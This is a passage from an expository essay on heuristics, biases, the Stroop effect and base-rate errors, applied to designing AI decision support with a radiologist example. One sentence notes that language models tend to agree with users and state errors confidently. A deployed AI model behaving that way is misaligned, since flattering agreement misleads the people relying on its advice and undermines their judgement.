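# Cognitive Heuristics and Biases and the Design of AI Decision Support

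## Judgement, heuristics and decision support: the basic ideas

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easier one. People use heuristics whenever they judge something they cannot know for certain. These shortcuts usually serve them well, but they also fail in systematic ways, which psychologists have studied for half a century. A decision support system, today often an AI model, gives a recommendation, warning or estimate to a person who makes the decision. Designers build these systems partly to compensate for the errors that heuristics cause. But people also use heuristics to judge the system's advice, so the system can remove one error and introduce another.

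### Why a useful shortcut errs predictably

The modern study of heuristics and biases goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) examined beliefs about uncertain matters, such as who will win an election, whether a defendant is guilty or what the dollar will be worth in future. People usually express these beliefs in phrases like "chances are", and occasionally as odds or probabilities. They can't look up the answer at the time, so they have to judge from evidence of limited quality. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people rely on a small number of heuristics, and described three: judging by resemblance, by ease of recall and by adjusting from a starting number.

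They explained the idea with an example from eyesight. The more sharply a person sees an object, the closer it appears. This rule has some validity, because within a scene farther objects look less sharp than nearer ones. But murky air also blurs objects, so people often overestimate distances when visibility is poor and often underestimate them when the air is very clear.

A model much simpler than real vision can illustrate why these errors are regular. Suppose blur is distance multiplied by the haziness of the air, *b* = *d* × *h*. Someone who judges distance from blur alone in effect assumes that the air has its usual haziness, *h*₀, and so estimates the distance as *b*/*h*₀, which equals *d* × (*h*/*h*₀). On an ordinary day, *h*/*h*₀ is 1 and the estimate is correct. On a day 50% hazier than usual, every hill seems 50% farther away than it is. Anyone who knows the cue and the weather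 can therefore predict the direction of the error without knowing anything about the person who makes it.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) discussed this example in an earlier version of the paper, a technical report of the same title for the US Office of Naval Research, and their remarks may be more useful to a designer than the example itself. People are generally unaware that blur affects their sense of distance, and they cannot switch the effect off. A sharply seen hilltop looks near even to someone who has read about the illusion. But people can learn to recognise the conditions that mislead them and correct deliberately. On a very clear day, for example, a hiker might allow for a summit being farther away than it looks.

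In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) returned to the example of people misjudging distance because haze blurs what they see, and found that the early account had missed something. Observers know whether the day is hazy and could use that knowledge to correct their estimates, but mostly they don't. A wrong estimate therefore requires both a misleading impression and a failure to correct it. A decision aid can change what the person sees or prompt the correction.

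The same lecture gives the definition of a heuristic that the 1974 article lacked. Kahneman and his colleague Shane Frederick called the process attribute substitution. A person asked to assess one thing instead assesses a related thing that comes to mind more easily, and reports the result as the answer to the original question. Kahneman's example is a survey that asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. Students who had just thought about their love lives apparently used them to judge how happy they were with their lives as a whole.

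Kahneman accepts that in some cases such people have just understood the question differently, since a question about who will win a basketball game can fairly be taken as a question about which team is stronger. He doubts that this is true in general, because educated people do not believe that "probable" and "similar" mean the same thing. He thinks they know what the question was and fail to notice that they have answered another. His definition leaves out anchoring, the pull of a number or answer seen earlier on a later estimate, although it was on the original list. An anchor makes one possible answer to the right question more prominent, but does not replace that question with a different one.

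Errors of judgement come in two kinds, bias and noise. Bias is error that goes in the same direction on average. Noise is unwanted scatter among judgements that should be the same, as when two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book *Noise*, compares judges to teams at a shooting range. A team with a bent gunsight hits the same wrong spot every time, while a team of poor shots hits all over the target. Someone looking at the back of the target, where no bull's-eye is visible, can still see the scatter but can't tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place.

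An organisation can measure noise by giving several people the same case, even if no one ever learns the correct answer, but it needs the correct answer to measure bias. Noise is often large. Kahneman and his co-authors cite a study of randomly assigned asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. They also cite software developers whose estimates for the same task on two different days differed by 71% on average. By a standard result in statistics, the average squared error of repeated judgements of one quantity equals the square of the bias plus the variance, so reducing noise improves accuracy even if the bias stays the same.

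Any claim of bias also depends on which cases are averaged. The hill-watcher's distance estimates are too long on hazy days and too short on clear days, and over a whole year these errors may nearly cancel. The yearly average alone would then show almost no bias.

### Fast and slow thinking

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Frederick put the puzzle to university students, and Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 at Princeton and 164 of 293 at Michigan got it wrong. Any of them could have checked their answer, but they accepted one that came quickly and looked about right.

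Psychologists attribute the quick answer and the check to different kinds of thinking. System 1 refers to processes that are fast, automatic, effortless and hard to control, and System 2 to processes that are slow, effortful and deliberate. In Kahneman's account, System 2 also monitors what System 1 produces, though rather laxly. Kahneman himself calls this language anthropomorphic, and it has misled many readers into imagining two little agents in the head or two regions of the brain.

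The brain does not contain two separate systems corresponding to System 1 and System 2. Keith Stanovich, who brought the labels into use in 1999, later gave them up for this reason. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, because many different brain systems do the fast work. They also define the two types by fewer features. Type 2 thinking draws heavily on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information, and it lets people reason about suppositions without mistaking them for facts. Type 1 processes run on their own without using working memory. Speed and the other features commonly listed usually accompany the two types but do not define them.

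So fast thinking is not necessarily wrong. Chess masters can take in a position at a glance because long practice has taught them to notice the right features. Slow thinking can also go wrong, since people sometimes reason carefully from a false rule. A designer who treats every quick judgement as an error to suppress will lose much of what experts contribute.

Opponents of the theory hold that a single kind of rule-following explains both intuition and reflection. *Only One?* (2013), a reply to Evans and Stanovich, argues that in their preferred model, quick processes supply a default answer and reflection may or may not step in, which seems much like the single-process theory they reject. If so, the two camps nearly agree on what matters for decision support: people reach an answer early and keep it unless something gives them a reason, and enough time, to reconsider. Kahneman lists conditions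 that make reconsidering less likely, including time pressure, doing another task at the same time and being in a good mood.

### What decision support is, and what it means to rely on it

Decision support is a kind of automation, which Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Unlike an autopilot, which flies the aircraft, a decision aid leaves the last step to a person. Decision aids take several forms, and what the person has to do depends on the form.

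A recommendation names an action, such as calling a patient back for more tests. An alert appears only when the system detects a problem, so people may take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. A score gives a number, and the user decides what counts as high. A default is an entry filled in beforehand, which the system treats as accepted unless someone changes it.

The newest form is the conversational answer, in which a large language model (an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language) discusses the case with the user. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why this form is hard to fit into older research. Unlike a label, which is right or wrong, a paragraph can be partly right, or can concern a matter of taste or ethics with no agreed answer.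 These models also present errors in the same fluent, often confident language as facts, and they tend to agree with the user.

Whatever form decision support takes, its effect depends on what the person does with the advice. Reliance means acting on the advice. Trust, as Lee and See define it, is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People often rely on the systems they trust, but not always. An operator may trust a system but not use it because time is short or setting it up is too much trouble, or may use a distrusted system because there is no alternative. Asking users how much they trust an aid therefore does not establish how they use it.

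People over-rely on decision support when they follow wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse in 1997, and Lee and See give industrial examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

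The goal is appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. How often people agree with the machine is a poor measure of this because, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a person who accepts everything an accurate system suggests will perform well without judging any of the advice. Their review found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, but no agreed way of measuring it.

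### The radiologist and the labelled scan

An imagined case can illustrate these ideas at each stage of design. A radiologist reads scans and decides for each patient whether to order further tests. An AI system labels the same scans "normal" or "suspicious", and it can miss a diseased patient or flag a healthy one. The radiologist may have information about the patient that the system lacks. Whether the patient has the disease becomes clear only later, if at all, through a biopsy or as time passes.

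A radiologist has to judge whether a patient is ill, which is a hard question. When there is a label on the screen, the radiologist may instead answer an easier one, whether the label is "suspicious". Kahneman's account of substitution gives no reason to think that the radiologist would always notice the swap.

As an example of reliance, suppose the radiologist forms a judgement before seeing the label. If the two disagree, exactly one is right, because there are only two possible labels. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes of such a disagreement.

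| Radiologist's first judgement | AI label | What the radiologist does | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the label | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the label | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the judgement | Incorrect self-reliance (a form of under-reliance) |

The scheme counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance only when the person's initial judgement was right. Raees and Papangelis's wider definition also includes a radiologist who misses a tumour and then accepts the wrong label "normal". Researchers using different definitions could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

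The two failures also do not always cause equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), on a chatbot for community health workers in India, argues for tackling over-reliance first, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The same reasoning applies to the radiologist as long as the old safeguards remain. But if the hospital has replaced a second human reader with the AI, ignoring a correct "suspicious" label leaves the patient worse off than before the system arrived.

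Someone designing this aid would first define what counts as an error and identify the errors radiologists make without the aid. They would then settle whether the radiologist, a fixed rule or both together should decide. After that, they would work out how radiologists will misuse the advice, by accepting it when it is wrong or dismissing it when it is right, and choose when the label appears and what appears beside it. Finally, they would test the radiologist and the system together, and keep monitoring them once the hospital depends on them.

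## The Stroop effect: how unwanted information interferes

Experiments on interference suggest that it would be harder than it sounds for the radiologist in the example to ignore the AI system's label and judge the scan alone. Interference occurs when information a person is trying to ignore slows or distorts their response. In the best-known example, the Stroop effect, people take much longer to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of a different colour, such as the word "red" in blue, even though they know the word doesn't matter.

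### Stroop's three experiments

Psychologists had known since the 1880s that people read a colour word faster than they name a patch of the colour. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, combined the word and the colour in one stimulus to measure how much each interfered with responses to the other. He arranged 100 colour words on a sheet, using red, blue, green, brown and purple, so that no word appeared in its own colour and each appeared equally often in the other four.

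In the first experiment, 70 students read the words aloud as fast as they could, correcting any mistakes. They took 43.3 seconds per 100 words in clashing ink and 41.0 seconds for the same words in black. Stroop thought the difference too small to be reliable.

In the second experiment, 100 students ignored the words and named the ink colours. They also named the colours of plain squares in the same order. Naming 100 colours took an average of 63.3 seconds for the squares and 110.3 seconds for the clashing words, an increase of 74%. Some students left mistakes uncorrected, so Stroop added a time penalty for each one. He admitted the size of the penalty was arbitrary, but it only raised the average for clashing words from 108.7 to 110.3 seconds.

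In *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, MacLeod (1991) repeated both experiments, with 50 people reading words and 40 naming colours, and got nearly the same results. His colour-naming times were slightly shorter, perhaps because he added no penalty for errors.

| Seconds per 100 items | Stroop, no clash | Stroop, clash | MacLeod, no clash | MacLeod, clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the words | 41.0 | 43.3 | 41.2 | 41.6 |
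| Naming the colours | 63.3 | 110.3 | 59.8 | 102.3 |

Stroop's third experiment tested whether practice would remove the interference. For eight days, 32 students named the ink colours of 200 clashing words a day. Their average time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds, while their time for naming plain colours fell by only 4.0 seconds, from about 29 to about 25. The extra time they needed for the clashing words fell from about 21 seconds to about 8, so practice reduced the interference by more than half but did not remove it.

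Practice also slowed the students' reading of colour words in clashing ink, from 19.4 seconds for 50 words to 34.8. The ink now interfered with reading the word, which psychologists call the reverse Stroop effect. The effect had mostly faded a day later, when the same task took 22.0 seconds. Stroop concluded that it is easier to revive an old habit than to strengthen a new one against it.

MacLeod points out that later writers often get these experiments wrong. They describe a single experiment with four conditions, or leave out the word-reading results. Some credit Stroop with a condition he never used, in which the word and the ink color agree. He timed whole sheets rather than single words, whereas most modern versions of the task time each word on a computer.

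### Speed, automatic reading and practice

The simplest explanation of the effect is relative speed. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) reports that people read a colour word in roughly 350 to 450 milliseconds and name a colour in 550 to 650. On this "horse race" account, the word is ready to be spoken first, and the person has to set it aside before naming the colour. The colour's name arrives too late to interfere with reading.

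The difference in speed between reading and colour naming does not fully explain the interference. If it did, giving the colour a head start should make it interfere with reading. Glaser and Glaser (1982) showed a patch of colour up to 400 milliseconds before the word, and it did not slow reading. In *A Horse Race of a Different Color*, Dunbar and MacLeod (1984) slowed reading instead, by turning the word upside down or otherwise transforming it. Even when people took considerably longer to read the word than to name its ink colour, the word interfered almost as much as usual.

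Another explanation is that reading is automatic. Skilled readers can't help reading a word they look at, but they name a colour only when they intend to, and doing so takes attention. This explains why words interfere with colour naming but colours hardly interfere with reading. Psychologists also reasoned in reverse, classing task A as automatic and task B as controlled if A was faster than B and interfered with it, but B did not interfere with A.

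In 1988 Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar showed that this test can give contradictory answers about the same task. They taught people to call four unfamiliar shapes by colour names such as "red" and "blue", then showed the shapes in colours that clashed with their names. After one day of training, the colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape did not interfere with naming the colour. By the usual test, colour naming was now the automatic task, although it had been the controlled one in Stroop's experiment.

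MacLeod and Dunbar went on training the same people for 20 days, with 144 trials a day for each shape. After five days, the shapes and the colours interfered with each other. After 20, the shapes strongly interfered with naming colours, and the colours no longer interfered with naming shapes. The colours were as easy to see on the last day as on the first, so only the amount of practice had changed. Automaticity therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and which of two responses interferes with the other seems to depend on how much the person has practised each.

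This matters for screen design because, if decision support works in the same way, the information that intrudes on a new user may differ from what intrudes after a year. A radiologist who has responded to thousands of labels, for example, may find them harder to ignore than a new user would.

### A model of competing pathways

Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into a small artificial neural network, a computer simulation made of connected units, each with an activity level between 0 and 1. One pathway carries the ink colour and another carries the word, and both lead to a pair of units that stand for the spoken answers "red" and "green".

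Suppose the model has to name the ink colour of the word "green" printed in red. The stimulus switches on the "red" unit at the start of the colour pathway and the "green" unit at the start of the word pathway. Activity spreads to a middle layer of units and from there to the answers. Each unit multiplies the activity it receives through each connection by that connection's strength, or weight, adds up the results and averages this total over time, so its activity builds up gradually. If the averaged total is *x*, the unit's activity is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). A small change in *x* therefore affects activity more when *x* is near 0 than when it is far above or below 0.

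The network learned its weights through practice. The researchers trained it on words and on colours, but never on both together, and showed it words ten times as often to represent people's greater experience of reading. After each round of training, a learning rule adjusted the weights to bring the network's answers closer to the correct ones. The word pathway ended up stronger. For example, the weight from a word to its middle unit was 2.63, compared with 2.20 for a colour.

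The model represents attention with two task units, one for naming colours and one for reading. Every middle unit has a built-in handicap of about −4, which keeps it almost inactive. When the task is to name colours, the colour task unit cancels the handicap in the colour pathway only. The middle unit for red ink then has a total of 2.20 and an activity of 0.90. The middle unit for the word keeps its handicap, so its total is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and its activity is 0.20. With no word at all, its activity would be about 0.02, so attention weakens the word pathway but does not switch it off.

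When the task is reading, the ignored colour has a total of 2.20 − 4 = −1.80 and an activity of 0.14. This activity is slightly lower than the ignored word's 0.20, and it reaches the answers over weaker connections. Together, these two differences explain why words disturb colour naming far more than colours disturb reading.

Finally, the model chooses an answer. Each answer has a counter that starts at 0 and changes at every step by an average of 0.1 times the gap between that answer's activity and its strongest rival's, with some random variation. The model gives the first answer whose counter reaches 1. A clashing word raises the activity of the wrong answer and lowers that of the right one, which narrows the gap, so the model usually still answers correctly but takes longer. Without the random variation, the right answer's counter reaches 1 in about 13 steps if the gap stays at 0.8, and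 in 25 steps if it stays at 0.4.

The simulation reproduced the main findings, including one that had puzzled earlier theorists. People name the ink color faster than usual when the word matches it, but this speedup is much smaller than the slowdown when the two clash. In the model, this happens because the activity curve flattens as the total rises. Raising a total from 2 to 3 increases activity by 0.07, while lowering it from 2 to 1 reduces activity by 0.15.

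The model's close match to the size of the effect is partly a result of fitting, because its builders adjusted how strongly attention suppressed the ignored pathway separately for each experiment they simulated. The model also implies that common words, which people read more fluently, should interfere more than rare ones. Monsell, Taylor and Murphy tested this in 2001 with words unrelated to colour and found that common words did not interfere more. If anything, rare words slowed people more.

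MacLeod and MacDonald, in *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect*, also doubt that an agreeing word helps people name a colour. They suggest that people sometimes read the word by accident, which is quicker, and that no one notices because the answer is right either way. In their experiments, bilingual people naming ink colours in English were faster when "red" appeared in red ink but slower when the French word "rouge" did. Both words agree with the ink, but only reading the English one produces the correct answer. Similarly, when a user agrees with an accurate decision aid, it is hard to tell whether the user judged the case or only repeated the aid's answer.

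### Where the conflict arises

Researchers still disagree about which stage of processing produces the interference. The conflict might be between the meanings of the word and the colour, between their sounds, or between the two possible spoken answers. The tasks themselves may also conflict, because any readable string of letters prompts people to read when they should be naming colours. Ordinary words such as "table", and even pronounceable nonsense such as "fanit", slow colour naming more than a row of x's does.

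Parris, Hasshim and colleagues (2021), in *The loci of Stroop effects*, reviewed the evidence and found that existing methods could not cleanly separate conflicts of sound, meaning and response, though they thought the evidence for a separate conflict between tasks was strong. In *Do Task Sets Compete in the Stroop Task*, most of the same team (Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, 2023) argue that well-practised links between words and their pronunciations might explain the results without any competition between whole tasks. They present this as a tentative alternative to their earlier view.

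Designers can act before this dispute is settled, because all sides agree that the word affects people who are trying to ignore it.

### What an instruction to ignore can do

A hospital might tell its radiologists to disregard the AI label until they have made up their own minds, but leave the label on the screen. Stroop's participants had a similar instruction and a much easier task. They named the ink color instead of reading the words aloud, but they still processed the words.

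Practice helps people ignore a distraction, but perhaps only that one. In *Overcoming Stroop Interference*, Reisberg, Baron and Kemler Nelson found that people who practised ignoring the digits 2 and 4 became less distracted by them. The benefit carried over to the words "two" and "four", but not to the digits 1 and 3. If labels work the same way, a radiologist who learns to ignore one kind of warning may have to learn again when the software changes.

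Changes to the display can have larger effects. Cohen and colleagues note that interference was sometimes more than twice as large when the colour and the word were parts of one object as when they appeared in different places. Parris and colleagues review experiments that shrank the effect by colouring only one letter of the word, and others that removed or even reversed it by making the words smaller so that they stood out no more than the colours. Moving a label away from the scan and making it less prominent should therefore reduce its influence, though separation alone did not eliminate interference in the laboratory. Hiding the label until the radiologist has recorded a first judgement removes the distraction while they make that judgement.

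Displays can also create a Stroop-like clash, for example by showing the word "normal" in red. Stroop's results suggest that people who read the word should lose little time, since clashing ink barely slowed reading. People who scan a list for red entries could lose more, because they are responding to colour while the word conflicts with it. But "normal" is not the name of a colour, and these experiments measured naming speed, not medical decisions. A hospital would have to test the display with the radiologists who use it to learn how often a red "normal" would mislead them.

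### Conflict in reasoning problems

The Stroop task is an imperfect comparison for a medical decision, because in the Stroop task people are told which information matters and almost always end up giving the right answer. When Stroop had people name the ink color of words that spelled a different color, 59% of them left some errors uncorrected, an average of 2.6 each in 200 responses. Uncorrected errors therefore made up less than 1% of all responses, and the interference mostly just slowed people down.

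When a scan and its label disagree, no one tells the radiologist which to believe. A misleading cue may then produce a wrong answer rather than a slow one, and the radiologist may never notice the conflict. We would expect this if, as Kahneman argues, deliberate thinking monitors intuition only loosely.

De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, tested whether people notice when a stereotype conflicts with the base rate, meaning how common something is before any evidence about the particular case. One problem of the kind they used describes a group of 995 women and 5 men. Jo, picked at random from the group, is a 23-year-old engineering student who likes loud music, beer and cruising with friends on Friday nights. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman? The description suggests a man, but the base rate favours a woman by 199 to 1. "Man" is therefore the better answer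 only if the description fits men more than 199 times as often as it fits women.

In the comparison problems, the researchers swapped the numbers so that the description and the base rate supported the same answer. Each of 247 students solved three problems of each kind and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They got 95% right when the description and base rate agreed and 20% right when they conflicted.

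Unlike Stroop's students, these students were much less accurate on the conflicting problems. But they were also about 10 percentage points less confident on them, and the difference was just as large when the researchers counted only the wrong answers. The drop in confidence appeared even on the first problem, before anyone could have worked out what the experiment was about. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* summarises other experiments in which people who gave the biased answer also took longer over conflicting problems, so interference can evidently make reasoning both slower and less accurate.

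The students' doubt seems to have been vague. In an earlier study, De Neys and a colleague asked people to think aloud over such problems, and those who went with the stereotype hardly ever mentioned the numbers. De Neys and colleagues conclude that people sense that their answer is questionable but cannot say why. This sensitivity may develop with age, since confidence fell by about 10 points among adolescents with an average age of 16 but by only 4 among those aged about 13.

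In brain scans, the anterior cingulate, a region that many researchers associate with detecting conflict, is usually more active when a word and its ink color clash in the Stroop task. De Neys and his colleagues also found it more active on conflicting base-rate problems, even when people answered wrongly. This shared activity does not establish a shared mechanism, because Parris and colleagues report that people with damage to part of the region have performed normally on the Stroop task.

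The drop in confidence has more than one possible explanation. De Neys and colleagues themselves consider that people may weigh the base rate against the description and find the description more convincing. In that case, the students' mistake was giving the description too much weight, not failing to resist a tempting answer. The two explanations call for different remedies. People who sense that they are wrong may need time and a reason to stop, while people who have misjudged the evidence may need to see how much weight the base rate deserves.

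Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, raise a more basic objection. Earlier researchers often supposed that people feel doubt because they quickly sense the logically correct answer. Kosourikhina and Handley suspect that this apparent sense of logic may be another set of shortcuts that happens to agree with logic in the problems researchers usually choose.

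They tested this with arguments that look valid but aren't. Suppose that every animal with a beak is a bird, and that a certain animal is a bird. It doesn't follow that the animal has a beak, because the rule allows for birds without beaks. But the conclusion is easy to believe, so belief and logic conflict, and people who sense the logic should feel some doubt. The 94 students in the analysis were instead more confident when belief and logic conflicted. They judged only 28% of these arguments correctly, with an average confidence of 72 out of 100. On invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, where belief and logic agreed, they judged 51% correctly, with an average confidence of 66.

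A second task helped to explain why. The students had seven seconds to judge each of a set of arguments built from nonsense words, so they couldn't rely on their beliefs. They accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Apparently, both kinds of argument seemed valid at first. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, the conclusion agreed with that first impression, so the students had no reason to doubt their wrong answer.

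The study used logical arguments, so it does not overturn the base-rate results. But it suggests that people feel doubt when their own quick impressions conflict, whether or not their answer is wrong. If so, a radiologist's unease is a poor safeguard against bad advice. A wrong label that contradicts the radiologist's first impression will probably cause some doubt, but if confidence falls only as much as it did among De Neys's students, the decision may not change. The radiologist may feel no doubt at all if the wrong label matches a mistaken first impression.

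## Identifying the errors people make without help

People's doubts are a poor guide to their mistakes, so a designer has to work out in advance which errors a task is likely to produce. The research that Tversky and Kahneman began around 1970 provides a list of candidates. But some famous results in psychology have failed to replicate, so it matters how well each candidate has held up.

The broadest checks come from the Many Labs projects, in which dozens of research teams ran the same experiments with the same materials. The first, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten appeared consistently, and two did not appear at all, including a claim that glimpsing the American flag makes Americans more conservative. *Many Labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people, and only 15 of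 them produced a statistically significant result in the original direction.

Klein and colleagues measured each effect by *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary within a group. If *d* is 1 and the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in one group gives a higher answer than about 84% of the other group. The flag's effect had a *d* of 0.03, compared with 0.50 in the original experiment. Most effects on judgement replicated much better.

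### Judging by resemblance

People who use the representativeness heuristic judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. A shy, tidy man seems likely to be a librarian because he fits the stereotype. Resemblance is often a good guide, but it doesn't reflect how common librarians are, how much evidence there is or how reliable the evidence is.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this with short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Participants then judged how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer.

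Bayes' rule combines a base rate with evidence about a particular case. Under this rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the odds before reading it multiplied by how much better it fits engineers than lawyers. The fit is the same for everyone who reads the sketch, so the odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times as high for participants told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers as for those told the reverse. But the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

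One sketch described Dick, a married man of 30 who had high ability and was popular with his colleagues. Nothing in it suggested either profession, so the right answer was 70% for one group and 30% for the other. Both groups said 50%. Participants gave the right answers when they had no sketch, so the uninformative sketch had led them to ignore the base rates.

Other researchers have not always found such complete neglect. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), a review, reports that a similar experiment by Ginosar and Trope found that people relied entirely on the base rate when the description was uninformative. Most studies fell between these two results, so "underweighting" is a safer description of the error than "neglect".

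Judging by resemblance also leads people to trust small samples too much. Tversky and Kahneman described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which recorded more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Of 95 students, 53 said about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The probability of such a day is about 15% at the small hospital and 7% at the large one, or roughly 55 days a year against 25. A manager comparing clinics' error rates can make the same mistake, because the smallest clinics tend to have both the best and the worst error rates by chance alone.

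A related error, the gambler's fallacy, is the belief that chance corrects itself, so that black is due after a run of red. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment on whether people make the same error about past events. They asked people to imagine walking into a casino and seeing a man roll three sixes, or two sixes and a three, and to guess how many times he had already rolled. People guessed higher after three sixes, although earlier rolls do not influence later ones. The effect was nearly as large as in the original experiment (*d* = 0.61 compared with 0.69) and was statistically significant in 83% of the samples.

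### The taxicab problem

A cab hits someone at night and drives away. In the city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests the witness in similar conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

Imagine 100 such accidents, with cabs of each colour involved in proportion to their numbers. Blue cabs cause 15 of them, and the witness correctly calls 12 of these blue. Green cabs cause 85, and he wrongly calls 17 of these blue. He therefore says "blue" 29 times and is right 12 times. As a formula, the probability is

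(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) ≈ 0.41.

The cab was more likely green than blue, even though the witness said it was blue. If he had said "green", the probability that he was right would be, by the same calculation, 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.03), or about 96%. So a witness who is equally accurate for both colours is much more likely to be right when he reports the common colour than when he reports the rare one. For his report of a blue cab to have an 80% chance of being right, he would have to identify colours correctly about 96% of the time.

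Most people do not reason this way. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the median and most common answers are both typically 80%, the accuracy of the witness. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) posed the problem with the colours reversed. Of her participants, 36% answered exactly 80%, and only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%. She reports finding the same pattern when she varied the order of the information, the base rate and the accuracy of the witness.

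People evidently understand base rates, because almost everyone answers 15% if the problem leaves out the witness. Bar-Hillel argues that they consider the base rate irrelevant once they have evidence about the particular cab. When Lyon and Slovic asked participants to choose among arguments about which information mattered, half chose the argument that only the witness counted, even though the correct argument was on the list.

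People give the base rate more weight when it seems to explain something. Tversky and Kahneman changed the cab problem so that the two companies were the same size but green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents. The calculation was the same, but the change made the green company's drivers seem reckless, and the median answer fell to 60%. People also gave the base rate more weight when the other evidence was vaguer. When Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with the information that the cab had an intercom, as did 80% of one company's cabs and 20% of the other's, the median answer was 48%.

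The same error occurs in medicine. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School how likely someone with a positive test result is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If the test never misses a case, then among 1,000 people there will be 1 true positive and about 50 false positives, so the answer is about 2%. Tversky and Kahneman report that almost half of the participants said 95% and only 11 gave the right answer. The average answer was 56%.

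People are prone to this error when they screen for something rare, as in detecting fraud, checking luggage or reading scans from healthy people. The same calculation applies when an AI system labels a scan "suspicious". If few of the patients are ill, most alarms from even a fairly accurate system will be false.

### Judging by ease of recall

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Common things are usually easier to recall, but so are recent, vivid or famous ones. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people feel a traffic accident is more likely for a while after they see an overturned car by the road.

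Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in a question that does not depend on memory. They asked people to estimate how many different committees of various sizes a group of 10 could form. Every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight, so there are as many possible committees of eight as of two, 45 of each. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Their explanation is that it is easy to picture ten people dividing into five separate pairs, but impossible to form even two separate groups of eight.

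At work, this error should appear whenever someone estimates a frequency without checking records. A radiologist who missed a rare cancer last month may see signs of it too often this month. Someone listing the ways a plan could fail may underestimate the risks that are hard to imagine.

Ease of association can also make people see patterns that don't exist. Chapman and Chapman showed untrained judges drawings of people by imaginary mental patients, along with each patient's diagnosis. The judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, even when the two rarely went together, apparently because suspicion makes people think of eyes. The same link was already part of clinical folklore. Clinicians who learn from experience which signs go with which disease could make the same mistake.

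Tversky and Kahneman extended their work on availability in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and their median was 4.7, although every word of the first kind is also a word of the second. The first Many Labs project supported anchoring with large samples but did not include availability, so these results lack that kind of support.

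### Starting from a number

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10 and 45 when it showed 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the wheel's effect on their estimates.

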